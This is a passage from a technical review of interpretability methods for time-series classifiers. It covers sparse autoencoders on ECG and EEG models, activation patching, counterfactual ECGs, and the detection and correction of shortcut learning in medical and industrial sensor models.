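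This contradicts CADENCE's main result, even for CSFM, the model that both studies examined. The type of concept doesn't explain the conflict, because Duan and colleagues also used 49 measurements when they applied their dictionary to the same German database, PTB-XL, and their best features beat the best raw dimensions in all five groups of measurements. Choosing on test data has too small an effect to explain it. A more likely reason is that CADENCE works with 100-millisecond pieces and takes each feature's maximum, whereas the benchmark seems to use one set of activations per recording. If so, CADENCE's advantage may come largely from picking out brief events, and researchers should take each raw dimension's maximum over the same pieces before crediting the dictionary.

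The benchmark also tested whether autoencoders trained from different random seeds find the same features. For each pair of seeds, it matched up to 256 of the most active features from each run so that their directions were as similar as possible. Even for the most consistent model, ECG-FM, the average cosine similarity was only 0.37 above that of random pairings. The spaces that the selected features span agreed better, with overlaps of 0.70 to 0.78 in a replication on a second database. Different runs thus seem to divide a similar space into different features, so it is risky to treat any one feature as a unit of the model's own computation.

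The autoencoders did better in the benchmark's tests that changed features than in those that read them. Either five dictionary features or five raw dimensions were adjusted until a linear predictor's estimate of one measurement changed by a set amount, and the resulting changes in the predictions of unrelated measurements were recorded. In CSFM, the average unwanted change was 2.13 times the intended one for the raw dimensions and 0.94 times for the dictionary, which is still far from selective. The dictionary caused less spillover in all five models tested, although only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements could be changed enough to qualify.

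### Evidence for and against superposition

If a layer holds many features in superposition, a larger dictionary should separate them better. In the benchmark's replication, the smallest dictionary, which had no more features than the layer had dimensions, gave the highest average correlation, 0.299. The largest, with 32 times as many features, gave 0.283, and 64% of its features were dead. This suggests that superposition isn't what makes these measurements hard to find. It doesn't rule out superposition, because the test covered only seven measurements and kept the number of active features fixed.

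Results for forecasting models are also mixed. Yıldırım trained autoencoders on PatchTST, a small forecasting transformer, and replaced its activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions. Making the dictionary eight times larger changed the forecasting error by only 0.214% on average, and multiplying the ten most active features by five also had little effect. In the much larger model Chronos, however, *Dissecting Chronos* reports that each of 392 single-feature ablations made the forecasts worse, with the largest effects in the middle of the encoder. Superposition may therefore depend on the size of the model and the variety of its training data, but no study covered here has varied these factors while keeping everything else the same.

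### Dictionaries for brain recordings

Before CADENCE, *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) had inserted a sparse autoencoder into a transformer trained on calcium recordings of brain activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, May 2026) examined three EEG models, SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM, each trained further to separate normal from abnormal EEGs. It used recordings from 3,036 people, about 30% of them abnormal.

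To check how much the dictionary loses, they first replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The AUROC for abnormality fell by at most 0.017 at any layer of any model, from starting values of 0.94 to 0.95, so the reconstruction keeps the information needed for classification. This is a weak test for a yes-or-no task, because a reconstruction that preserved only the direction separating normal from abnormal would also pass.

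The researchers then looked for features related to abnormality, age, sex and medication. They report TCAV scores, but compute them from the output of a probe fitted to the dictionary features instead of the gradient of the class score. A high score means the probe detects the concept in most of the recordings that have it. Unlike the original TCAV score, it is not evidence that the diagnosis depends on the concept.

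Their steering experiments test something closer to use. To suppress abnormality, for example, they ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the concept's, and set a growing share of them to their average values in normal recordings. Fixed probes then measured how well abnormality and a second concept, age, remained readable. The selectivity score is the area between the two curves,

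Δ = ∫₀¹ (AUROC of the other concept − AUROC of the target) d*f*

where *f* is the share of features changed, minus the same area when the features come in random order. The subtraction matters, because changing enough features at random may also damage one concept sooner than the other.

Some concepts passed this test, and the researchers could remove them while leaving the other concept readable. In other cases, the intervention was no more selective than changing random features, and it damaged the whole representation. Age and abnormality were sometimes so entangled that suppressing one corrupted the other, which is a serious risk when using a dictionary to correct a biased model. As in the ECG studies, however, the probes measure only what is still readable in the activations. Finding out how the diagnosis changes requires the model's own classifier.

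Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues trained a small network to translate activations into a frequency spectrum, so that a neurologist could read the changes. It recovered 77% to 82% of the variance in amplitude but almost nothing about phase. The spectra can therefore show that an intervention reduced slow waves or restored the alpha rhythm, but not whether it changed the shape of a sharp discharge, which depends on phase.

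### Does a response to alpha removal make an alpha feature?

A common way to name a feature is to remove a pattern from the signal and see whether the feature reacts. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, show that this can easily mislead. They filtered the alpha rhythm (8 to 12 Hz) out of EEG recordings and measured how much this changed the share of inputs on which each dictionary feature was active. For comparison, they removed an equally wide band at 30 to 34 Hz. Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and depth, removing alpha had 7.33 times as much effect on average.

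Alpha waves are much stronger than waves at 30 to 34 Hz, however, so removing them changes the signal more. To make the comparison fair, the researchers mixed the more heavily altered version of each recording with the original until both altered versions differed from the original by the same amount. For example, if removing alpha changed a recording eight times as much as removing the other band, they mixed one part filtered signal with seven parts original. This reduced the average ratio from 7.33 to 1.42, but alpha still had the larger effect in 19 of the 27 combinations.

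The remaining difference varied between models, with an average ratio of 1.81 for REVE and 1.41 for another EEG model, CBraMod, but only 1.02 for an image model that received the EEG as a picture. The EEG models are therefore probably somewhat sensitive to alpha, but the result depends on how one measures the size of a change. When Cao and colleagues instead divided the original effects by the spectral energy removed, the ratio was 0.28, and it was below 1 in all 27 combinations. With only one control band, the study also can't show that the features respond more to alpha than to other rhythms.

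The researchers then took the features that had reacted most selectively to the removal of alpha and correlated their activity with the strength of the alpha rhythm in unaltered recordings. The correlations had an average absolute value of 0.143, compared with 0.101 for other features that were about equally active. Some were positive and others negative, with an average of −0.073. Some of these features may respond to alpha only in one part of the brain or in short bursts, which this test would miss, but as a group they do not detect the alpha rhythm's overall strength.

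## Interventions on the network and on the signal

A unit can respond to every spike without affecting the prediction, as the spike filter does when its weight is the same for both classes. Its activation may still correlate with the class score across thousands of recordings, because both can depend on the same pattern in the signal. To find out whether the prediction depends on the unit, an experimenter has to change only the unit's output and check whether the prediction changes.

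### Ablation

Ablation removes part of the network:

1. Run a recording through the trained network and note the class probability.
2. Run it again, but replace the unit's output with a fixed value before the next layer receives it. The value is usually zero or the unit's average over many recordings.
3. Compare the two probabilities.
4. Repeat this for many recordings, and for randomly chosen units as a control.

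In the original spike example, the class "spike" scores 1 and "no spike" scores 0. Setting the filter's feature map to zero lowers the "spike" score to −1 and the probability of "spike" from 0.73 to 0.27, so the prediction depends on the filter. If the filter had a weight of 3 for both classes, both scores would fall by 2 and the probability would stay the same.

As with deleted samples, zero is not always a neutral replacement for a unit's output. If the output normally stays between 5 and 6, setting it to zero may ruin the prediction even if the unit carries no useful information. Replacing the output with its average, 5.5, avoids most of this problem.

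A trained network may also rely on a part that its task does not require. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) zeroed the attention heads or the feed-forward networks (which process each position separately) in trained forecasting models to test what those models relied on. To test whether forecasting required attention, they also trained PatchTST from scratch without it, and its forecasts were within a few percent of the full model's. They point out that these interventions act on whole components and don't show that a model uses the individual features their probes had found.

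### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a unit's output with the output it had for another recording. The experimenter picks a "clean" recording that the network classifies correctly and a "corrupt" one that it gets wrong, then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the clean recording and store the activations of the chosen unit, head or layer.
2. Run the corrupt recording, but substitute the stored activations at that place. The later layers compute their outputs as usual.
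3. Measure how far the probability of the correct class rises.

This direction, called denoising, tests whether the activations are sufficient to restore the right answer. The reverse, noising, copies activations from the corrupt run into the clean one and tests whether the originals were necessary. The two can give quite different results. Suppose two units each output 1 for the clean recording and 0 for the corrupt one. In one network either unit is enough for a class score of 1, and in another both have to be active:

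| | Either unit is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupt run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupt run with one clean activation | 1 | 0 |
| Clean run with one corrupt activation | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupt run with both clean activations | 1 | 1 |

Patching one unit at a time finds nothing in the first network when noising, or in the second when denoising. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examined this blind spot in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, patching two places at once made the interaction predicted by the connection between components over ten times more visible, in mean square, than patching one.

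### A transformer that identifies speakers

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed use of patching on a time-series classifier. The experiments use the JapaneseVowels dataset, in which nine men pronounce two Japanese vowels and the task is to identify the speaker. Each recording has 12 channels, which describe the spectrum of the voice in successive short frames. The network has three convolutional layers, then three transformer layers with eight attention heads each. It takes each feature's maximum over time and computes the class scores from these maxima. After training on 270 recordings, it misclassified nine of 370 test recordings, an accuracy of 97.57%.

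The main experiment used two recordings of the same speaker. The network gave the correct speaker a probability of 1.0000 for the first recording but only 0.107 for the second, which it attributed to someone else. Replacing the output of all the heads in the first transformer layer raised the second probability by about 0.89, to nearly 1. Doing the same in the second or third layer had a smaller effect.

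They then patched one head at a time. Patching only head 6 of the first layer (they count heads and time steps from 0) raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.79. Patching any one of four other heads in that layer also restored the correct label, while heads in the later layers typically added less than 0.20 each.

Finally, they patched head 6 one time step at a time. About half of the 25 steps had almost no effect, and steps 6 and 8 slightly lowered the probability. Steps 1, 16, 21 and 23 each raised it by more than 0.05. The 25 effects add up to about 0.43, compared with 0.68 for patching the whole head.

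### Why the parts do not add up

Kalnāre and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.43 and 0.68 to interactions between time steps. But such a gap can appear without any interaction, because effects that multiply the odds do not add as probabilities. Raising the probability from 0.107 to 0.787 multiplies the odds by about 31. If each of the 25 steps independently multiplied the odds by the same factor, 1.147, one step alone would raise the probability by only 0.014, and the 25 separate gains would total 0.35, less than the 0.43 they observed.

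The choice of scale can also hide an interaction. The researchers ranked all combinations of layer, head and time step by their separate effects and applied the strongest ones together. The separate gains in probability from the top five sum to 0.42, and applying all five together gave a gain of 0.43, so their effects appear to add up almost perfectly. On the odds scale, however, the effects overlap considerably. If each had multiplied the odds by as much as it did alone, the five together would have reached a probability of about 0.78 instead of 0.54.

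The sixth patch gives clearer evidence of interaction. It was among the strongest on its own, but adding it to the other five lowered the probability from 0.54 to 0.48. With ten patches, the probability reached 0.74. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of language models, cites work by Zhang and Nanda showing that patching results can vary substantially with the measure and the method. Reporting log-odds alongside probabilities would therefore be sensible.

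### Attention weights and causal effects

An attention map is much cheaper to produce than hundreds of patches. Kalnāre and colleagues calculated one for head 6 by averaging the weight that each time step received from all 25 positions:

*Sₜ* = (1/*T*) Σᵢ *Aᵢₜ*

where *Aᵢₜ* is the weight that position *i* gives to step *t*, and *T* is the number of steps. The weights were concentrated on a few steps, notably some near the end. The steps with large causal effects were also few, and two of them, 21 and 23, were near the end, but steps 1 and 16 mattered as well. The researchers compared the two patterns by eye and did not calculate a correlation.

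An attention head multiplies the weight on each position by a value computed from that position, so a large weight does not imply a large contribution. If a head gives weight 0.9 to a position with value 0 and weight 0.1 to a position with value 5, its output is 0.5, all of it from the second position.

The attention map shows which positions the head takes information from, whereas the patches replaced the head's output at the positions that receive it. Step 21 may matter because the head moves information there from step 3, so a disagreement between the two measurements would not show that either is wrong. An experimenter could test the attention map directly by changing only the values the head takes from a heavily weighted position.

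Patching the output at step 21 therefore doesn't show that the sound at step 21 matters. Even before the first head, the three convolutional layers, with filters of length 5, 3 and 3, have mixed information from nine neighbouring frames. Step 21 may also contain padding instead of sound. *Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks* (Kalnare, 2025), the thesis behind the study, reports that the original recordings were 7 to 29 frames long and that the software padded or cut them to 25, so step 21 would be padding in any recording of fewer than 22 frames.

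### How far the circuit generalises

Patching the first layer has a strong effect partly because everything after it receives its output. Replacing all its heads is therefore close to replacing the corrupt recording with the clean one, which would restore the clean prediction by definition. The two are not equivalent, because a connection around the attention heads still carries information from the corrupt recording. The patch shows that the first layer passes on enough information to identify the speaker, but it does not show that the network makes its decision there.

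Kalnāre and colleagues repeated the experiment with one other pair, from a different speaker. The first layer again had the largest effect, raising the probability from 0.185 to 0.855. The most influential head was now head 3 instead of head 6, and it added only about 0.19, too little to bring the probability to one half. Its influential time steps were 0, 3, 17 and 23.

The researchers describe the first pair's results as evidence of a sparse circuit, in which a few heads are responsible for most of the classification. But five heads were each sufficient on their own, which suggests redundancy. If so, removing head 6 while the network processes a recording it classifies correctly might change very little. They used only denoising, so they did not test this.

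Both recordings in each pair came from the same speaker. A useful control would be to copy activations from a third speaker's recording. If the prediction then changed to the third speaker, the head would carry information about speaker identity. If the probability of the original speaker rose anyway, the patch might be disrupting whatever caused the mistake.

Even a well-replicated circuit would not show which property of the voice the heads respond to. Kalnāre and colleagues began to investigate what the network detects by training a sparse autoencoder on the first layer's feed-forward network. One dictionary feature was most active at step 22 in recordings of one speaker, where three channels peaked together and a fourth dipped. This is evidence that the feature responds to that pattern, but they did not remove the pattern from the recordings or change the feature to see whether the prediction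 changed. Kalnāre says in the thesis that the aim was to find out whether the methods work on time series, not to explain the network fully.

### Which signal properties a transformer keeps

In *Unveiling Signal Property Usage in Transformers for Time Series Classification*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Munasinghe and Wickramanayake combined ablation with reconstruction to link attention heads to signal properties. They trained a decoder to rebuild the input from a transformer's final activations, then masked one head at a time and measured what the rebuilt signal had lost. They used wavelets to measure six properties: frequency, amplitude, phase, trend, seasonality (a regularly repeating pattern) and sharp transitions. If a property dropped by more than 20%, they considered the masked head responsible for extracting it.

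They tested a standard transformer and three specialised designs on engine recordings (FordA), heartbeats (ECG5000) and human movements (UCI HAR). Masking heads in the standard transformer had little effect on any property. TrajFormer showed moderate drops, mainly in frequency, amplitude and trend. TARNet showed clearer drops, including in sharp transitions, and GTN had the largest and most even drops. In general, lower layers specialised in amplitude, frequency and sharp transitions, while deeper layers specialised in trend and seasonality. Sharp transitions stood out on FordA, while frequency and trend stood out on ECG5000.

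Munasinghe and Wickramanayake interpret small drops as weak use of the signal's properties. But they measured the reconstruction, not the class score, so their results concern what the activations encode, which a classifier may not use. Small drops could also mean that several heads carry the same information, as in the network where either unit is enough. TARNet learns to reconstruct its input as well as classify it, so its activations probably preserve more of the signal, whether or not classification needs it.

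A more direct test would be to change one property of the recordings and count how many predicted labels change. For example, an experimenter could remove the trend from the FordA recordings or smooth their sharp transitions.

### Naming a feature after what it reacts to

Comparing the effects of different edits to the signal can also mislead if the edits differ in size. In the EEG study by Cao and colleagues, removing the alpha rhythm at first had a much larger effect on the dictionary features than removing a control band. When the two edits were made the same size, the ratio of their effects fell sharply, to 1.42.

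Even the average ratio of 1.42 may overstate the difference, because a few large ratios among the 27 can raise the average. The average change in the share of inputs on which a feature was active was 0.000364 for alpha, only 17% larger than the 0.000310 for the control band. The test recordings also came from only 2, 4 and 15 people in the three datasets.

Cao and colleagues distinguish three claims that researchers often treat as one. A feature is sensitive if it changes when someone edits the signal. Its response is specific if it is larger for the targeted edit than for a range of other edits of the same size. Calling something an "alpha feature" is a stronger claim, because the name states what the feature represents. By these definitions, their own experiment shows more than sensitivity but does not establish specificity.

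Another complication is that the TopK autoencoder keeps only the 32 features with the highest values for each input, so whether one feature is active depends on the values of the others. Suppose it kept only one, and feature A had a value of 3 because of the alpha rhythm while feature B had a value of 2.5 for an unrelated reason. If removing alpha lowers A to 2, B becomes active instead, even though the pattern B detects has not changed. This may help explain why, in 23 of the 27 combinations, the features that had reacted most selectively to alpha removal were on average slightly less active when alpha was strong.

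To justify calling the feature an "alpha feature", an experimenter would have to show that its value rises with the strength of alpha in unedited recordings, and that removing other rhythms to the same extent affects it less than removing alpha does. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the classifier uses the feature, which would require a separate test.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is an edited recording that is as close as possible to the original but receives a different label. Deletion tests remove whatever a saliency map ranks highest, whereas a counterfactual method searches for the edit. In the standard formulation, by Wachter and colleagues, the method looks for the signal *x*′ that minimises

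λ(*b*(*x*′) − *c*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *b*(*x*′) is the network's output, *c*′ is the desired output, *d* is a distance from the original *x*, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The spike example shows what such an edit can reveal. Lowering the peak of [0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0] from 3 to 2 only produces a tie between the two classes. Lowering it further to 1 doesn't break the tie, because the neighbours start to count as small spikes. Both of these edits do flip the label to "no spike":

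| Edited signal | Sum of absolute changes | Square root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.9, 1.8, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 1.21 |
| 0, 0.5, 1.4, 2.3, 1.4, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 1.14 |

The second signal has a higher peak than the tie at 2, but the network no longer classifies it as a spike. The label therefore depends on how steeply the signal rises and falls as well as on its height. None of the saliency maps for this example showed this. Which edit is smaller depends on the distance used. With the first distance, the user would see a lower spike, and with the second, a broader bump.

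Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, found the same tension in real methods. Evolutionary methods, which breed and select candidate edits, changed as little as 10% of a series. Unconstrained optimisation could change over 70% of the time points, each by a tiny amount. A cardiologist can understand a changed T-wave far more easily than small changes spread across the whole trace.

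### Native Guide

Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, keep the edits realistic by borrowing them from real recordings. Their method, Native Guide, works in four steps:

1. Find the training recording closest to the original that belongs to a different class.
2. Use a class activation map to find the short stretch of that recording that matters most.
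3. Copy this stretch into the same place in the original.
4. If the label does not change, lengthen the stretch and try again. In the worst case, the result is the entire borrowed recording.

They tested it on a three-layer convolutional network with five small datasets and compared it with the method of Wachter and colleagues. They judged the realism of the counterfactuals with four outlier detectors, which are programs that flag data unlike the rest. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that each detector flagged for ECG200. This dataset contains single heartbeats that are either normal or show a heart attack.

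| Detector | Wachter and colleagues' method | Native Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 28% | 26% |
| Local outlier factor | 22% | 2% |
| One-class support vector machine, raw signal | 50% | 16% |
| One-class support vector machine, distances between subsequences | 44% | 13% |

Delaney and colleagues call Native Guide's counterfactuals consistently more plausible than those of the older method, which often produced erratic spikes. These spikes explain much of the difference. Native Guide did better in most of their comparisons, but on a set of hand movements the local outlier factor flagged 23% of its counterfactuals as outliers, compared with 19% of the older method's. The outlier detectors also disagree too much for any of them to replace a cardiologist's judgement, flagging from 2% to 26% of the same heartbeats.

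Native Guide tests the network's dependence on the edited stretch more directly than the class activation map it starts from, because the edit changes the network's label. It doesn't show that only this stretch could change the label, or that the whole stretch was needed to change it. The search starts in the region the map highlights, so another map might lead to a different explanation for the same heartbeat.

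### Close to the boundary

A counterfactual lies just across the decision boundary, the border between signals that get different labels, so it helps show where the boundary is but is also fragile. In the spike example, both edited signals score −0.1 against 0 for "no spike", so a little noise could change the label back.

Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, measured this fragility for four methods. On ECG200, a version of Native Guide failed to produce a valid counterfactual for 28 of 100 heartbeats. The researchers then added noise to the valid counterfactuals. When the noise had a standard deviation 0.4 times that of the signal, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from Native Guide and from TSEvo, an evolutionary method, kept their new label. The network still classified more than 65%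 of the original recordings correctly with three times as much noise.

This matters less when the counterfactual is used to explain the network, since the smallest edit that changes a label has to end near the decision boundary, than when someone treats it as advice or as a typical example of the other class. CoMTE, another method in the test, held up better under noise, but it replaces whole channels with those of a real recording. An ECG200 heartbeat has only one channel, so CoMTE replaces the entire heartbeat with another patient's, and the user has to work out which of the many differences mattered.

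### Counterfactual ECGs

Newer ECG methods use a generative network to keep the edited trace realistic. In *CoFE*, Jang, Song and Jo (2025) use counterfactual ECGs to show how wave heights and the intervals between waves affect predictions of atrial fibrillation and potassium levels. They report that the changes agree with established medical knowledge. Unlike a saliency map, a counterfactual comes with a measured change in the network's output. However, a generator trained on real ECGs may add the usual signs of a disease together, even if the network needs only one of them.

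In an example from *ExECG* (2026), editing an ECG raised the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.7712. Some of the changes were clinically relevant, but the edit may also have introduced irregular wave shapes and more variation in wave height, which can't be directly attributed to the disorder. The rise in probability resulted from the whole edit, so it doesn't show whether the network responded to the clinically relevant changes or the others.

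*Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* examines a network that detects weak pumping of the left ventricle in patients with left bundle branch block. The researchers gradually edited one patient's ECG to raise the network's score. The main text attributes the rise mostly to taller R-waves and narrower S-waves, while the figure caption emphasises a longer QRS complex, a longer QT interval and altered T-waves. All of these may have changed together. Undoing one change at a time and recording the score would show which changes the higher score depends on.

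### From the edited signal to the units

Counterfactuals treat the network as a black box. In the spike example, a network with the single filter [-1, 2, -1] and a network that combines separate rise and fall filters could have the same decision boundary. Their counterfactuals would then be identical, even though the detector is a single unit in one network and a direction in activation space in the other.

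A counterfactual could still help to find the units, because it provides a better pair of recordings for activation patching than two separate utterances or heartbeats. Two recordings of the same speaker differ in length, loudness and timing as well as in whatever caused the error, but an ECG and its counterfactual can differ only in, say, the P-wave. If copying one head's activations between them also transferred the change of label, and copying activations between pairs that differed in some other wave did not, that would be good evidence that the head responds to the P-wave and that the network uses its response. Neither Kalnāre and colleagues' experiments, which locate influential heads, nor the counterfactual studies, which identify a pattern, find both the heads and the pattern.

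## Shortcuts found in practice and studies of people using explanations

Developers hope explanations will reveal when a classifier relies on something they never intended, so that they can correct it. In *Right on Time*, Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) carried out both steps, explanation and correction, on sensor data from a factory press.

### A press that runs at different speeds

The press forms parts from a strip of sheet metal, and a force sensor records each stroke. Kraus and colleagues simulated a defect by changing the stiffness of the springs on the plate that holds the metal down, which made the parts tear. They recorded 2,264 normal and defective strokes at six speeds, from 80 to 225 strokes a minute, and converted each recording to 4,096 samples. Speed changes the friction and the forces but not the quality of the parts.

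The training data contained normal strokes at the three lowest speeds and defective strokes at the three highest, and the test data contained the reverse. A network that recognised only the speed would therefore get every test recording wrong. A convolutional network averaged a test accuracy of 0.66 over five training runs, so it had learned something about the defect as well.

An expert had marked four stretches of the signal that vary with speed, where the plate touches down, the press starts to draw the metal, it finishes drawing, and the plate lifts off. Together they make up about a quarter of the recording. Integrated gradients showed that the network relied mainly on the middle two. Kraus and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty on the saliency map:

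*L* = classification loss + λ × (1/*D*) Σ (*aₜeₜ*)²

Here *eₜ* is the map's score for sample *t*, *aₜ* is 1 in the marked stretches and 0 elsewhere, and the sum runs over all samples of all *D* recordings. In a single recording, two marked samples with scores of 0.5 and 0.2 would add 0.29λ to the loss, while an unmarked sample with a score of 3 would add nothing.

Penalising the middle two stretches raised the test accuracy to 0.78. New maps showed that the network still relied on other speed-dependent parts of the signal, and penalising all four stretches raised the accuracy to 0.82. The maps of the corrected network are weak evidence that it ignores speed, because the training forced down the scores in the penalised stretches. The higher accuracy on the reversed test data is much better evidence.

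A network trained on normal and defective strokes at the same speeds reached 0.95, but on a different test set, so the remaining gap does not measure how much the penalized network still relies on the shortcut. The penalty may also have removed useful evidence, because the defect was in the plate's springs and two of the marked stretches are where the plate touches down and lifts off.

Kraus and colleagues describe the dataset as naturally confounded, but only the effect of speed on the forces is natural. Their choice of training data created the link between speed and defects. The expert knew about the effect of speed without the saliency maps. The maps showed which of the affected stretches the network used, and that the first correction was incomplete.

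### When the shortcut has no position

A mask over time cannot isolate a hum that runs through the whole recording, so Kraus and colleagues also penalised the network for relying on particular frequencies. To test this, they added a different sine wave to each class in public training sets. On FordA, a dataset of engine recordings, the added waves reduced a convolutional network's test accuracy from 0.91 to 0.73, and the penalty raised it to 0.83.

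They compute the frequency map by taking the Fourier transform of the time map instead of using an inspection layer. For the eight-sample wave with two cycles, the usual time map is [1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0], and its transform wrongly peaks at zero and four cycles. Their version of integrated gradients ignores the sign of each sample, which changes the time map to [1, 0, -1, 0, 1, 0, -1, 0]. The transform then correctly peaks at two cycles, but the time map's scores no longer add up to the filter's output.

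Correcting one shortcut can leave a network relying on another. In a set of sleep recordings, the researchers inserted one shortcut at a fixed time and another at a fixed frequency:

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No shortcuts inserted | 0.62 |
| Both inserted, no penalty | 0.10 |
| Both inserted, time penalty only | 0.24 |
| Both inserted, frequency penalty only | 0.04 |
| Both inserted, both penalties | 0.48 |

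The correction needs few annotations. When the time shortcut was the only one in the sleep data, masks for 5% of the recordings gave an accuracy of 0.53, compared with 0.54 with masks for all of them. However, the correction also needs data without the shortcut, which the researchers used to choose λ. A developer with such data would notice the drop in accuracy without any explanation, though not its cause. On one set of machine recordings, stopping the training when accuracy on clean data stopped improving worked almost as well as the penalty for one network (0.91 against 0.93) but much worse for another (0.67 against 0.98).

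### A false signal in lead II

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) inserted a recording fault into the PTB-XL database. They replaced the first second of lead II with a constant high value in half of the ECGs that showed a thickened left chamber. They then trained a residual network to recognise 23 heart conditions.

Adding the same fault to every test recording made the network wrongly diagnose a thickened left chamber in 43% of the patients without one, compared with almost none before. Overall accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, about the drop expected if the errors affected one of 23 conditions. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

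The researchers knew which shortcut they were looking for and tried three ways of finding it from relevance scores. The first grouped recordings with similar scores. The recordings with the fault formed a clear group, but not an unusual one, since they made up half the class. A search only for unusual recordings could have missed the shortcut because the network used it so often. The second method compared the network's units and found an outlying set that responded to the fault. The third looked for typical patterns of relevance within the class, and one of these patterns covered the affected half.

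They then compared several corrections. One penalised the gradient in the first second of the recording, and another penalised the gradient along a concept activation vector for the fault. A third subtracted the activations along that vector at prediction time, without retraining the network.

| | False positives with the fault | Share of relevance in the first second | Distance of TCAV score from 0.5 |
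|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Penalty along the concept vector | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Subtraction of the concept vector | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The explanation scores do not reliably reflect these improvements. With the first correction, the network made fewer false diagnoses, but the share of relevance assigned to the fault rose. Pahde and colleagues treat a TCAV score of 0.5 as a sign that the network does not rely on the concept, yet the scores moved slightly further from 0.5 as the network's reliance fell. The false-positive rate is more reliable because it measures how often the network makes a false diagnosis when the fault is present.

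### Discoveries and prior suspicions

Explanations have revealed a previously unknown shortcut in only a few cases. The clearest are an ECG classifier's apparent reliance on the mean of the trace, which Vielhaben and colleagues found with frequency maps, and the slow drifts in the EEG recordings that Truong and colleagues' network scored highest. Neither finding shows how many predictions depend on the unintended feature. Bender and colleagues found noise highlighted in some misdiagnosed ECGs, but this noise would be a shortcut only if it was correlated with a diagnosis in the training data.

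Tests that measure reliance more directly usually start from a suspicion. Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, tested whether classifiers built on foundation models use traces of the recording equipment. They fitted one linear classifier to data in which the equipment was associated with the diagnosis, and a control classifier to the same data, reweighted to remove the association. They then reweighted the test recordings so that the association was either the same as in training or reversed. Their measure of reliance is

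*G* = (*A*ₛₐₘₑ − *A*ᵣₑᵥₑᵣₛₑd for the exposed classifier) − (the same difference for the control)

where *A* is the AUROC. For example, if the exposed classifier falls from 0.85 to 0.65 and the control from 0.80 to 0.78, *G* is 0.18. Subtracting the control's drop removes the part that has nothing to do with having learned the association.

For EEG, the researchers created the association themselves by varying the reference, which is the electrode or average against which the other voltages are measured. Reversing the association lowered the exposed classifier's AUROC by 0.20 to 0.22 and did not affect the control. Removing two directions from the exposed classifier's activations brought it back to the control's level.

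The ECG results are closer to practice because they used the real device labels in PTB-XL. In the model ECGFounder, removing a single direction eliminated 91% of the excess reliance on the device. For a pair of devices with almost no association with the diagnosis, the test found no reliance. In another model, CLEF-Small, the direction for the device also carried information about the diagnosis, so removing it automatically would have lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.039.

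A network trained on EEG can learn to recognise the person instead of the condition it is meant to detect. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) examined a chronic stress dataset with 70 recordings from 17 people. Fourteen of them had the same label in all their recordings, so recognising the person was usually enough to know the label. An earlier evaluation, with recordings from the same people in both the training and test data, had found balanced accuracies from 0.67 to 0.90 across four random splits. When Lin and colleagues tested three foundation models and five conventional methods on people absent from the training data, accuracy was between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than guessing. The two evaluations also differed in other ways, so the gap in accuracy is not an exact measure of the shortcut's effect.

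They also tested whether the models encoded people's identities. Across four datasets, differences between people accounted for 13 to 89 times as much of the variation in activations as they would in random data. Erasing the linear directions that identified people improved decoding of the label by 6 to 12 percentage points in datasets where each person appeared under both conditions. When each person has only one label, this method cannot separate identity from the label, because erasing everything that identifies the person also erases the label.

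Part of the identity signal comes from the smooth background of the EEG spectrum, in which power falls with frequency at a rate that differs between people and stays fairly stable over time. Removing this background from the recordings made people harder to identify from the activations of two models, by 9 to 19 percentage points, but had no measurable effect on the third. These findings did not rely on saliency maps.

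### How many shortcuts go unnoticed

Finding a shortcut with an interpretability method shows that the method can work, but not how often it fails. Researchers rarely publish searches that find nothing, and such a result could mean either that the network uses no shortcut or that the method missed it.

Some researchers nevertheless treat an unremarkable saliency map as reassurance. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence from other atrial tachycardia mechanisms* describes a network that distinguishes causes of a fast heart rhythm. Its saliency maps highlighted the activity of the upper chambers, as expected, and not the QRS complex. The researchers take this to suggest that the network does not use unexpected features. But all their recordings came from one centre and one recording system, and a map that shows where the evidence lies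 cannot rule out that a trace of that system overlaps the activity of the upper chambers.

Measuring the rate of missed shortcuts requires a blind trial. One team would train many networks, some on data with an inserted shortcut and some on clean data. A second team, without being told which were which, would use the explanations to decide whether each network had a shortcut and what it was. The trial needs clean networks to count false alarms, because an analyst could avoid missing shortcuts by suspecting every network.

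The number of networks tested also matters. If the analysts found all of 20 hidden shortcuts, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. If they had tested only one network and found its shortcut, the miss rate could be as high as 95%.

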